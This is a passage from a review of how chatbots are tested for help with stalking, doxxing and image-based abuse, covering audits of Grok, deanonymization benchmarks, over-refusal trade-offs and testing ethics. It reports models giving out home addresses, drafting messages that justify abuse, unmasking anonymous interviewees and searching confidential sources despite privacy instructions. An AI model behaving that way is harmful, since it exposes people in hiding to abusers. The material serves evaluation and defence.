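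It is much weaker evidence about how safe the other four were. Harrison Dupré does not say how many times the reporters tried each prompt or which versions and settings they used. If the reporters tried each prompt once, a chatbot that gave harmful advice three times in ten would have had a 70% chance of refusing. They also seem to have chosen requests they expected to be revealing, which makes sense for journalists looking for a fault but means the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

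The charity Refuge has published even less about the test that Emma Pickering described to McGlynn and colleagues. CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* adds that the team asked about posting harmful messages without being traced, but it does not name the chatbots or say how many questions the team asked or how often the chatbots refused. Without these details, nobody else can repeat the test, and developers cannot tell whether their own products failed.

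Refuge's experience with survivors still makes its choice of questions valuable. Refuge might have good reasons not to publish their exact wording, which could help abusers. It could instead publish the product names, dates, settings and number of attempts, and give the prompts in confidence to a regulator or another research team. Futurism's test shows that naming the products does not require a large budget.

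### What audits miss

The evidence from X covers only what people did in public. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found that people had also used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit pictures than Grok on X, including full nudity. An audit limited to X would have recorded a big improvement in mid-January and missed the worst output. Private use may also matter more for stalking, since someone planning to follow a former partner has little reason to discuss it in a public thread.

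Auditors also depend on companies that may not want to be audited. X refused the data request, and Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that the platform also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems. If researchers must break a platform's rules to collect data, only those with strong institutional support are likely to try, and the platform can shut down their accounts.

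An audit of real use can only find harm after it has happened. AI Forensics published its first report on 5 January, more than a week after users began making the images. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

The results also go out of date quickly. Bouchaud's figure of 53% no longer described Grok on X by mid-January, less than two weeks after the report came out. Companies can change a filter or a default setting overnight without changing the product's version number, so even an auditor who repeats a test exactly may be testing a different product.

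Testing the complete product before release would avoid some of these problems. Testers could use new accounts with ordinary settings, then rerun the same cases whenever the company changed a safeguard. They could also run each case on the model alone, which would help show whether a failure came from the model or from something the company had added. But an unreleased product has no repeat offenders or backlog of complaints, so testers would have to simulate both to find out whether its moderators can handle them.

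## Whether a test can tell an abuser's request from a victim's

A woman who suspects that her former partner has hidden a tracker in her car might ask a chatbot where people usually put such devices. A man who has hidden one might ask the same question to learn where his victim will look, and a parent worried about a teenager's new boyfriend might ask it too. Requests for a home address overlap in the same way. A process server, who delivers court papers, often has to ask for the address of someone who is avoiding them, and a stalker can word the request identically.

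If two people type the same words, no model can tell them apart from the words alone. More detail does not necessarily help, because the user supplies the detail. A man whose wife has fled with their children can say that she abducted them, and he may believe it. Such claims can sway people too. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which observers found a victim less believable, and the perpetrator less abusive, after the perpetrator claimed to be the injured party.

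A test can therefore measure whether a model's answer changes when a stated fact should change it, and stays the same when the fact is irrelevant or can't be checked, but it can't measure whether the model detects abusers.

### Matched test cases

Testers can use matched cases, which are versions of a request that differ in only one stated fact. If they run each version enough times, any consistent difference between the answers must come from that fact. The examples in the table are invented.

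| Fact that changes | Request | First version | Second version | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Read a woman's messages in secret | She is the user's wife | She is a stranger | Declines both, since neither woman has agreed |
| Purpose | Learn how people find hidden trackers | The user wants to check their own car | The user has hidden one in someone else's car | Helps only in the first |
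| History | Find a cousin's new address | They lost touch years ago | The cousin has a protection order against the user | Declines the second, and may offer to help write a message in the first |
| Claimed role | Find a former partner's address | The user gives no reason | The user claims to be the former partner's victim | Withholds the address in both, and explains in the second how to get protection |

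A model that refused everything would pass on relationship and fail on purpose, so a benchmark needs pairs of both sorts.

There is good evidence that people judge a response differently when they know the context. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmful-looking request with a safe and an unsafe context. The contexts are based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the acceptability of sharing information depends on the setting and the people involved. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's summary of the data, also titled *CASE-Bench*, the 450 requests came from an older benchmark, and about 21 people rated each of the 900 pairs of request and context. Context changed people's judgements by more than chance could plausibly explain (p < 0.0001), but the p-value doesn't measure how large the effect is.

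Seven language models judged the same items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority of raters 89% of the time and GPT-4o 78%. If the raters had always followed the context, a model that ignored it would have scored 50%, so both models took some account of it. Sun and colleagues found that the commercial models disagreed with the raters mainly in the safe contexts, which suggests that the models were too cautious more often than too permissive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

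CASE-Bench leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that users can lie about their reasons. Its contexts are true by design, so when the researchers write that the person asking has a legitimate reason, the raters accept it. In a real conversation the user supplies the context, so a model could agree with the raters every time and still give an address to a stalker who invents a plausible reason. A benchmark for these harms would have to include claims that the model can't verify and measure how much more help the model gives when a user makes each claim.

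The same image can also serve a harmless or an exploitative goal, so *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues) pairs safe and unsafe conversations about images. A photo of a woman outside her house, for instance, could come from a friend or from someone trying to work out where she lives.

### Chatbots that repeat the abuser's account

The relationship between the user and the target is one detail that models get wrong. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, the Barcelona study of 320 situations, found that ChatGPT and Claude were more willing to justify abuse when the target was a wife or partner than when she was a stranger. Lyu and colleagues compare this to the law's long reluctance to intervene in violence at home.

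The four systems that almost never refused wrote messages that repeatedly used excuses familiar from research on violent partners. The messages played down the harm, shifted responsibility to the woman or appealed to rights the relationship supposedly gave the man.

In 43 of Claude's 54 failures, the reply contained a warning as well as the justification. Claude typically began by acknowledging that the behaviour was wrong, then redescribed it as communication or care between committed partners, and ended with the message the user had asked for. Lyu and colleagues counted these replies as failures because the user could ignore the warning. If they had counted only replies without a warning, Claude's failure rate would have been 0.7% instead of 3.4%.

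ChatGPT complied with 82 of 400 requests when the target had shown only discomfort and with 9 of 400 when she had clearly said no, but with 36 of 400 when she had blocked the man, reported him or consulted a lawyer. Lyu and colleagues describe an incomplete decline from the mildest resistance to the strongest. But compliance also rose fourfold between the clear refusal and the strongest resistance, when the danger should have been most obvious. Of those 36 cases, 33 concerned a spouse or long-term partner. The model may have treated legal action as part of an ordinary dispute between a couple, though the study can't establish the reason.

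All six systems refused nearly every request when the researchers added a notice that they were evaluating it under the European Union's directive on violence against women. Even the most permissive systems could therefore refuse. But every request in the study was abusive, so a chatbot that refused any message mentioning a wife would have scored perfectly, and the results don't show that the notice would be a good safeguard. To find out whether it causes over-refusal, the researchers would need legitimate counterparts to these requests, such as a woman asking the chatbot to explain her husband's excuses.

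The same team's study of the apology letter tests the reversal of victim and offender more directly. Lyu and colleagues kept the woman's request the same but varied her partner's reason for wanting to track her. The five models that sometimes wrote the letter declined 45% of the time when he spoke only of love, and 67% when he claimed to be protecting her. When she explained that a former girlfriend had cheated on him, which cast him as a victim, the rate was again 45%.

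### How well chatbots help people who are being abused

A chatbot can also fail survivors by giving them bad answers. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) had experts check chatbots' answers by hand. The researchers took 431 questions from earlier research, some in survivors' own words and others adapted from descriptions of abuse, and added 752 similar ones from Reddit and Quora. They kept the 385 in which someone wanted technical help with abuse involving an intimate partner, and selected 193 of those to cover 17 types of abuse and 28 ways of carrying it out. Of the 193, 54 looked as though an abuser might have written them, which left 139 for judging how well the models help survivors.

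The study tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots for people facing partner violence, Ruth and Aimee, which are built on Claude and GPT. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. Experts assessed 268 answers, made up of GPT-4o's answers to all 139 questions and the other three models' answers to 43 each. Two researchers rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, using guidance from domestic violence organisations and other authoritative sources. An answer could be rated unsafe for leaving out a warning the survivor needed.

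The experts found fault with 86% of the answers. The paper's introduction gives 81%, apparently because it counts ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete answers but not unsafe ones. Essential safety warnings were missing from 60% of the answers. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers, 54%, and Aimee the highest, 74%. The two specialised chatbots were no better overall than the general ones.

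Some of the advice was useless. The models suggested a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, 21 times for problems it can't solve, such as spyware already on the phone. They advised someone whose former partner had posted a sexual video of them to change passwords. When survivors asked about intimate images, the models often failed to mention StopNCII.org, a service that creates a digital fingerprint of a picture so that participating platforms can remove copies. The most common omissions were more dangerous. In 88 cases the models didn't tell the user to avoid alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and in 80 they didn't warn that changing a device or account could make the abuse worse.

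None of the four models refused a question, so all four would have scored perfectly on a test of over-refusal. However, the researchers told GPT-4o and Claude that the user was a victim who wanted to stay safe, and these two models might have responded differently to a survivor who asked the same question without that context.

Survivors could not easily tell which answers were poor. In a survey, 114 of them rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult that would be. The chatbot Aimee received the highest average confidence rating, although experts had found its answers the least safe. Survivors did not rate the answers that experts considered perfect significantly differently from the others, but there were only 22 such answers, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Survivors raised the danger of retaliation 72 times in their comments, so many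 of them noticed a risk that the chatbots had overlooked.

Prakash and colleagues also sent the models the 54 questions that might have come from abusers. All four models answered some of them, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two-thirds. However, the researchers again told GPT-4o and Claude that the user was a victim, and they told Ruth that the user legally owned the devices. The results for these three models suggest that an abuser can get help by claiming a legitimate role, but the researchers would have to send the same questions without the claims to measure how much the claims mattered. It is also uncertain whether abusers wrote the 54 questions, because the researchers could judge the writers' intentions only from the wording.

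A parental-control app and stalkerware (software for secretly monitoring someone's device) can have the same functions and differ mainly in whether the use is legitimate and the person being monitored has consented. Prakash and colleagues found that the models often treated parental-control apps as legitimate because app stores allow them, even though someone could install one on a partner's phone without permission.

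#### Newer models on a wider set of questions

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well out of date. It used 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, drawn from Reddit posts that the researchers reworded to protect the people who wrote them. Each of nine topics has 50 questions, and one topic is harassment, including stalking.

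Experts wrote a separate scoring guide for each question. A response's score is the share of available points it earns by including important facts and avoiding specified mistakes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the guides to score five responses per question from each model, or 40,500 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' scores.

The average score was 82%, both overall and for harassment. GPT 5.0 did best, with 87%. But 14% of responses scored below 65%, and the researchers found the most serious failures in situations such as domestic abuse. One model told a user who was hiding from an abuser to wear a disguise to the shops, since "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Most models explained how to remove spyware without mentioning that removing it suddenly could provoke violence. In response to a question about stalking, models dismissed possible location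 tracking as mere intimidation.

This average is consistent with the 86% rate of faulty answers in the earlier study. HelpBench gives partial credit, so a response can score 82% and still omit the most important warning, whereas Prakash and colleagues counted any answer with a significant flaw as imperfect. HelpBench also includes many easier questions, such as how to recognise a scam.

Its scoring would need to change before anyone used it to measure over-refusal. The published scoring guide for a question about Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, gives 13 points for correct statements and 8 for avoiding false ones. A model that refused to answer would still get 8 of the 21 factual points, or 38%. A benchmark for this field should record refusals separately.

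HelpBench assumes that every user is honest. This is reasonable for a test of advice, but it means the benchmark can't show whether the same answers would help an abuser. Even honest users may need different answers. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* presents a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios, with and without information about the user, to show that the same response can carry different risks for different people. Instructions for removing spyware, for instance, may be fine for someone who lives alone but dangerous for someone who lives with the person who installed it.

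### What refusals cost legitimate users

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests about trackers and addresses, 50 of them abusive. A rule that refuses 90% of the abusive requests and 30% of the rest would refuse 45 abusive requests and 285 legitimate ones. Legitimate requests would make up 86% of the 330 refusals because they far outnumber abusive ones.

The share of refusals that fall on legitimate users depends heavily on how common abusive requests are. If only 10 in 1,000 requests were abusive, 97% of the same rule's refusals would fall on legitimate users. In a benchmark with 500 of each, the figure would be 25%. A balanced benchmark can measure both of the rule's error rates accurately, but a reader who looked only at the refusals would think the rule works far better in practice than it does. Testers should publish both rates so that others can apply their own estimate of how common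 abuse is. The study by Prakash and colleagues, in which 54 of 193 questions were suspicious, can't provide that estimate because the researchers searched for questions about abuse and then selected them for variety.

A rule may be worth having even if most of the people it refuses are legitimate users, provided that helping an abuser does much more harm than refusing a legitimate user. The table compares one such rule with a more lenient rule that refuses 60% of abusive requests and 4% of the others, with no rule, and with a complete ban. Each wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm, and the last three columns give the total harm if helping one abuser counts as 5, 20 or 200 units.

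| Rule | Abusers helped | Legitimate users refused | Cost at 5 | Cost at 20 | Cost at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50 | 0 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lenient | 20 | 38 | 138 | 438 | 4,038 |
| Strict | 5 | 285 | 310 | 385 | 1,285 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The lenient rule is best if helping an abuser is less than about 16 times as bad as wrongly refusing a victim. The strict rule is best from there up to 133 times, and a complete ban is best above that. People who disagree about how much a model should refuse may therefore agree on all the test results and disagree only about this ratio.

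The field needs more than one ratio, because a single ratio treats every wrongful refusal as equally bad. Refusing a woman who is looking for a tracker hidden in her car could endanger her life, while refusing a process server may cause a delay. The harm from helping an abuser also varies. Revealing the current address of someone in hiding could lead directly to an attack, and most people with a legitimate reason to contact that person can go through a court, a lawyer or the police. That favours a strict rule for private addresses. A lenient rule makes more sense for advice on finding a tracker in one's own car, because the advice mostly helps people who are being tracked and is much less useful to the person who hid it.

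### Whether a safe alternative resolves the conflict

A model can refuse part of a request and still help. For example, it could decline to find a former partner's address but explain how to apply for a protection order, which would be useful to a survivor and of little use to a stalker. *FalseReject* (2025), a resource for reducing over-refusal, treats such answers as a goal. Its annotators considered whether a blanket refusal would miss a chance to guide the user, and whether a safe but relevant answer would be better. A benchmark that gave credit for such answers would stop rewarding models for refusing whenever a request looked suspicious.

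This resolves the conflict when the legitimate user can achieve their purpose without the dangerous information, as with many requests for addresses. It doesn't work when the victim and the abuser need the same information, such as where people hide trackers. The tester still has to decide which error is worse, because a model that offered only a helpline number wouldn't help a victim find the tracker in their car, and one that gave a full answer would also inform the person who put it there.

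Scoring alternatives can also hide a failure. When the five less consistent models in the apology study wrote the letter agreeing to the tracking, 83% of the replies also offered support, such as assuring the woman that she was not at fault. Lyu and colleagues therefore scored support separately from refusal, on a scale from 0 to 3. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the woman sound advice, averaging 2.36 for support, but wrote the letter in 88% of its replies. Llama 4 Maverick declined 82% of the time, but with little explanation, and averaged only 0.76 for support. A combined score could make these two models look similar.

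For stalking and doxxing, a grader could likewise record separately whether the reply contained the risky information and whether it helped the user. The first result should override the second when the information is a private address, because good advice doesn't make the address less dangerous. The grader also needs to check that any alternative the reply offers is safe. Many of the answers that Prakash and colleagues examined would have looked helpful to someone who didn't know that changing a password can provoke an abuser.

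Even when the user is clearly the victim, it may not be obvious what would help her. Lyu and colleagues treat declining to write the apology as part of a protective response, because the letter puts the abuser's version of events into her own words. They compare this to the approach of an advocate, who would help her think the request through and leave the decision to her. But some women in her position may want the letter to calm a partner who is frightening them that evening, and a refusal could leave them less safe. The researchers did not consult survivors about this, and benchmark designers who scored the letter as a failure would be deciding the question for them.

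## Whether a refusal protects the person being looked for

A refusal protects the target only if the user ends up without the information. A stalker who can't get an address from a chatbot may get it from a website, and the chatbot may tell him which one. Most tests don't check whether the user finds the information after the refusal.

### Plain requests for an address

In December 2025, reporters at Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, in prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Maggie Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok immediately gave a correct, current home address for ten of them. It gave an out-of-date home address for seven and a correct work address for four. It gave somebody else's details in a dozen cases and flatly declined only once. The counts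 total 34, so at least one name must fall into two groups.

Ten of 33 names is 30%, but with so few names the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 47%. The figure also leaves out much of the danger. A stalker can wait outside an office as easily as outside a house, and a wrong address can send him to a stranger's door. Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses that the reporters had not asked for. A grader for such requests should record separately whether the details were right, whom they belonged to and what the model added without being asked.

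The OECD's database of AI incidents classifies these disclosures as actual harm rather than a risk, because Grok had already given out the information (*Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, 2025).

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similarly simple requests from Futurism. In *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the US privacy organisation EPIC, Sherman (2026) asked those three chatbots and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to find one. Both listed kinds of public records and mentioned people-search sites, which collect and sell personal details. Gemini named several of these sites. ChatGPT named none at first, but gave ten when Sherman asked for them. Both also warned that using an address to stalk or harass someone is illegal.

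A benchmark that ended after the first message would have recorded four complete refusals. But the request named nobody, so no chatbot could have supplied an address, and the refusals don't show what each would do with a real name and a search tool. The later answers are also hard to grade, because they have legitimate uses and a search engine returns much the same list. Whether they count as failures depends on how much they add to what the user could already find.

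### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li's *AGENTDOXX* (2026) is a much larger test of a different kind of doxxing, which is working out who is behind an anonymous text. It covers 822 people from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and invite questions. A language model extracted facts about each person from web pages they had linked to. GPT-5.4-mini then used these facts to write an invented interview about how the person uses AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers.

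The questions were based on real interviews published by Anthropic. Thirty people judged a mix of real and invented interviews and told them apart only 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li tested nine models in 15 configurations, each a model with particular reasoning and search settings. They explicitly told each one to identify the speaker. Configurations with search could run up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers hid any r/IAmA results.

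The five best configurations named the right person for 47% to 48% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. A response counted as correct if any of its suggested names was right, so these percentages alone overstate the models' reliability. In the six strongest configurations, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, but 89% to 97% of the names the models marked as high-confidence were correct. A user could therefore discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them.

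Wen and Li tested four models with and without search. Turning search off made all four worse at identifying speakers but did not prevent it. Three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 3%. Models are less likely to have learned much about a private person, so search probably matters more for most stalking targets than it did for these speakers.

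Being hard to find protected the speakers best. Once a speaker's name appeared in the search results, the models identified the speaker 91% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53% of interviews. On average, a configuration correctly named, with high confidence, 51% of the professors, whose work is easy to look up, but only 6% of the actors.

#### Masking the text

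The researchers also tried to protect the speakers by editing the interviews. They chose 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the speaker, so the rates are higher than for the full set. The 12 configurations in this part of the study identified an average of 75% of these speakers from the unedited text. Standard software that masks names, places and similar details reduced the average to 62%, and at least one configuration still identified 85% of the speakers. The software did not remove ordinary descriptions of a job or project, which can identify someone when combined.

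Paraphrasing the masked text lowered the average to 46%, and replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%. Removing names is therefore not enough to anonymize survivors' posts for a benchmark, and even a reworded post may identify its author.

### Names that a model finds but withholds

Wen and Li's most useful result for test design came from a third kind of protection, which was instructing the models not to identify anyone or do anything that might help identify them. Average accuracy on the same 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%, a bigger drop than any of the edits produced.

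The search records show that counting every response that names nobody as protective overstates the protection. The 12 configurations produced 1,716 responses, of which 989 named nobody. In 37% of those 989, the speaker's name had already appeared in the search results, and in 58% the models described the speaker with details such as occupation, employer and field of research. One response withheld the name but gave a description that would have worked as a search query to find it.

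The table shows six of the configurations.

| Configuration | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it | Name appeared in search results despite the instruction | Withheld the name but described the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97% | 0% | 62% | 99% of 139 responses |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95% | 0% | 18% | 6% of 143 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 86% | 13% | 71% | 35% of 124 |
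| Kimi K3 | 97% | 7% | 33% | 55% of 133 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 50% | 67% | 25% of 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 57% | 75% of 4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro found the name in most cases and almost always described the person, while GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting usually did neither. A grader who checked the answers only for names would give both the same perfect score. Testers therefore need to grade the search record as well as the answer, and to check the answer for descriptions as well as names.

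A name that the model encountered but left out of its answer is less serious than one it revealed, because the user may never learn it. It still matters, because many products show links to the pages a model consulted, and a later question may draw the name out. Testers should also distinguish a name that appeared in a search result from one that the model used as a search term. In one of Wen and Li's examples, a model ran two searches for the speaker's real name before returning an empty answer, so it had clearly kept trying to identify the person.

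*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between instructions and behaviour when agents chose where to look for personal information. Five open-weight models opened confidential sources in an average of 30% of runs, although public sources or the user could have supplied the same information. A general privacy instruction made little difference on its own, but combining it with labels marking each source's intrusiveness roughly halved the rate.

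Developers' rules can support grading the search itself. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces examples from a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. In one, a user asks for the home addresses and other private details of everyone at a company. In the unacceptable response, the agent starts looking them up, so a grader could fail the agent before it found anything.

Checking the search record isn't enough, because a model that recognises someone from its training data may not need to search. Testers should also ask at least one follow-up question, as Sherman did, and see whether the model then reveals what it withheld.

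### How other studies compare

AgentDoxx is one of several recent tests of how well models can identify or profile people. In another, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly named 226 users, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

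Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether models identify people when nobody has asked them to. Their benchmark, InferLink, gives each model two invented tables of ten records, one of them anonymous. Only one person appears in both. When the researchers asked for an ordinary business analysis, Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. When they used the same tables but named a person and asked for that person's anonymous record, the rates rose to 98% and 85%.

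The models seldom refused, but GPT-5 refused 25% of requests to find a named person in records of places and times, compared with 5% for other kinds of records. Ko and colleagues suggest that such requests look more like surveillance. That would be encouraging for stalking tests, but the difference comes from only 20 cases of each kind.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent to find everything it could about a person from a name and an affiliation. They tested it on 30 researchers who had agreed to take part, then on 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds who checked the results. The agent found an average of 68 facts about each volunteer, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. For one volunteer, it worked out a weekly routine and the location of the family home, which no single source contained.

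The rates were much lower in a study of anonymised Google searches. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find the search records of 98,501 named people, and Google checked the suspected matches. The team succeeded for 0.094%, or roughly 90 people. Each match took three hours' work and cost €105 on average.

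| Study | What the searcher starts with | What it has to find | How the researchers know the answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Li | An anonymous interview | The speaker's name | They based each interview on a known person | 47% to 48% for the five best configurations |
| Lermen and colleagues | A summary of anonymised posts | The user's name | Users had linked their own profiles | 67% |
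| Ko and colleagues, InferLink | Two invented tables | The person who appears in both | They wrote the tables | 13% to 77% for an ordinary analysis; 72% to 98% for a named target |
| Chen and colleagues, volunteers | A known person's name and basic details | As many facts as possible | The volunteers checked | 68 facts per person, 92% correct |
| d'Entremont and colleagues | A known person's public profile | That person's search records | Google checked | 0.094% |

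The tasks differ too much for these rates to be ranked. Wen and Li, like Lermen and colleagues, studied how to put a name to an anonymous text, which is the danger for a woman who posts about her former partner under a pseudonym. But a former partner who is trying to find her already knows her name and is more likely to want her new address. Chen and colleagues come closer to testing this, but they group home addresses with other locations, so their results don't show how often the agent found a home address. Of the tests described here, only Futurism's measured success at finding home addresses, and it used 33 names.

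The subjects also differ from many stalking targets. Everyone in AgentDoxx had publicised themselves on Reddit, and Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as the risk for the general population. Lermen and colleagues make a similar point about people who link their accounts. Someone in hiding may have removed as much as possible from the internet, which would lower the success rate. But an abuser who knows the target could give a model far more information than an anonymous interview contains, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

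Privacy instructions also gave inconsistent results across these studies. In InferLink, they reduced Claude's success with named targets from 98% to 3%, but Claude's task-completion score also fell from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5 improved almost as much on privacy, and its task-completion score fell by only 0.05. Chen and colleagues found that a privacy instruction caused almost no refusals at any stage of their agent's work. Developers can't assume that an instruction that works in one product will work in another.

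### What an abuser could find anyway

Sherman points out that people-search sites often sell addresses for a few dollars or even cents, rarely with a serious background check, and that abusers have used them for decades. An attack success rate doesn't measure whether a chatbot makes this worse. If a user could have found the same address elsewhere in five minutes, the refusal may only delay him by that long.

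To measure uplift, testers need a baseline of how often people succeed without the model, given the same time and money. Ideally, they would compare three groups searching for the same consenting volunteers. The first would have a search engine and a few dollars for people-search sites. The second would also have a chatbot that refuses to give addresses, and the third would have a version with that safeguard switched off, which only the developer could easily provide. The table gives invented results.

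| People being looked for | Found without a chatbot | Found with one that refuses | Found with one that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people listed on people-search sites | 80 | 81 | 85 |
| 100 people who have removed their listings | 10 | 14 | 30 |

The chatbot that answers helps users find only 5 more of the people on the sites (first row), but 20 more people in the second row, where it triples the number found. Its success rate alone would make it look most dangerous to people on the sites, because its users found 85 of them, most of whom would have been found anyway. The refusal protects 4 people in the first row and 16 in the second. The chatbot that refuses still gives some uplift, for example by suggesting where to look.

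The people who benefit most from a refusal may be a minority, but a model usually can't tell whether it is being asked about one of them. A small average uplift would therefore be a poor reason to let it give out addresses.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for doxxing. Lermen and colleagues write that their agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, but they did not time any investigators. Chen and colleagues come closest. They had three doctoral students in computer science profile the same 30 researchers. The students took an average of 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took slightly longer, at 21 minutes, but found 96 facts for less than $3, and 93% were correct. With GPT-4o, it found 70 facts in about five minutes but refused 30% of the time.

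This suggests a large advantage for the agent, but the number of facts found is a poor measure of danger. Many of the facts concerned publications and other achievements, and a stalker may need only one address. The study also compared the agent with students working without it, so it didn't measure how much the agent would help a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses a better design, comparing novices without AI, novices with AI, experts, and models working alone. For doxxing, the first two groups matter most, since few abusers are professional investigators.

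Such a study could be fairly small. If the true rates were 10% and 30%, as in the second row of the table, about 60 searches per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. At 18 minutes per search, three groups would take less than 60 hours in total. But detecting the smaller uplift from a chatbot that refuses (10% to 14%) would take about 1,000 searches per group.

Testers should also record how many people each group has found after, say, 5, 15 and 60 minutes, because a test with a single one-hour limit could miss differences in speed. Harrison Dupré argues that people-search sites can be crowded and hard to use, while Grok combines their contents with other sources quickly. If so, most of the uplift could be in speed, which would matter if some abusers give up when a search takes too long.

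The research is thin partly because privacy researchers have concentrated on other risks, such as models repeating their training data. In *Position* (2025), Mireshghallah and Li warn that agents with search make cyberstalking and doxxing easier for people without technical skills. In their review, work on this kind of data gathering made up only 0.2% of published research. Most of the studies described here came out after that review.

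### Whose details testers may look up

A realistic doxxing test has to search for someone, and a successful search exposes that person's details to the testers and possibly to the company whose product they are testing. Researchers have dealt with this by searching for people who consent, invented people, or people whose information is already public.

Consent is the fairest basis for testing on real people, and it produces good evidence because the subjects can say whether the results are right. Chen and colleagues also helped some of their volunteers get material about themselves removed from the internet. But checking about 8,000 facts for a single tool took so much work that they limited that part of the study to 30 people. Volunteers also can't consent for anyone else. Grok gave Futurism the addresses of relatives and of strangers with similar names, so testers who run live searches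 should expect to find such details and delete them.

Testing with invented people avoids this problem. *Let My Data Go* (2026), a study of whether data brokers honour requests to delete personal information, used two fictitious identities, checked to ensure that neither matched a real person, because the researchers considered using real ones ethically problematic. Invented identities work for testing how a company handles a request, but they can't show whether a chatbot would find someone's address, because an invented person doesn't have one.

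Testers could solve this by writing a small set of web pages about invented people and giving the model a search tool that covers only those pages. They could include a woman who has moved to escape a former partner, with traces of her new life scattered across several pages. Ko and colleagues did something similar with tables, and could release their benchmark because it exposes nobody. A closed test can show whether a model searches for her and what it reveals, but not how well it would do on the real internet.

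Using public information allows much larger tests, but the subjects have not agreed to be targets. The people in AgentDoxx, for example, had chosen only to identify themselves on Reddit. Wen and Li therefore keep the interviews and answers private and plan to let other researchers run tests through a controlled service. Lermen and colleagues did not try to unmask genuinely pseudonymous users of Hacker News or Reddit, and did not release their data or code. These precautions protect the subjects but make the results harder for others to check.

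All three of these teams also tried to identify people in the interviews that Anthropic had published with details removed to protect the participants. Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 participants and found 43 matches that passed repeated checks. They notified Anthropic and published no names. Their search showed that the risk was real, but it also meant looking for people who had reason to think they were anonymous. Harrison Dupré hid the personal details in Futurism's screenshots but does not say whether the 33 people had agreed to the test.

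A closed set of invented people seems the best choice for a published stalking benchmark, with a smaller group of consenting volunteers for live searches and for measuring uplift. Testers should not run live searches for people in hiding, even with their consent, because a search could leave their names and new locations in a company's records. Volunteers who have removed their own listings could stand in for them.

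## How image-based abuse can be tested without committing it

If a tester uploads a photo of a real woman and gets a chatbot to undress her, the tester has helped to make a sexual image of her without her consent. Deleting the image doesn't undo that, whereas a tester who finds a volunteer's address can delete it. The company may also keep a copy of the image.

A test that generates sexual images of children may itself be a crime. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that such material does harm as soon as it exists, while other synthetic content does harm only when shared. Many people would dispute the second point for sexual images of adults. Ding and colleagues count making such an image without consent as abuse, and in England and Wales it is an offence. Keeping the results private is therefore not enough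 to solve the problem for testers.

### BodyBench

One solution is to test on people who don't exist. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) did this in *BODYBENCH* to evaluate tools that protect photos from AI editing. Before posting a photo, the owner uses such a tool to add noise too faint to see, which should spoil later attempts to alter the photo. Developers had tested these tools on harmless edits, such as a new background, but not on nudification, which means altering a photo to make the person in it appear naked.

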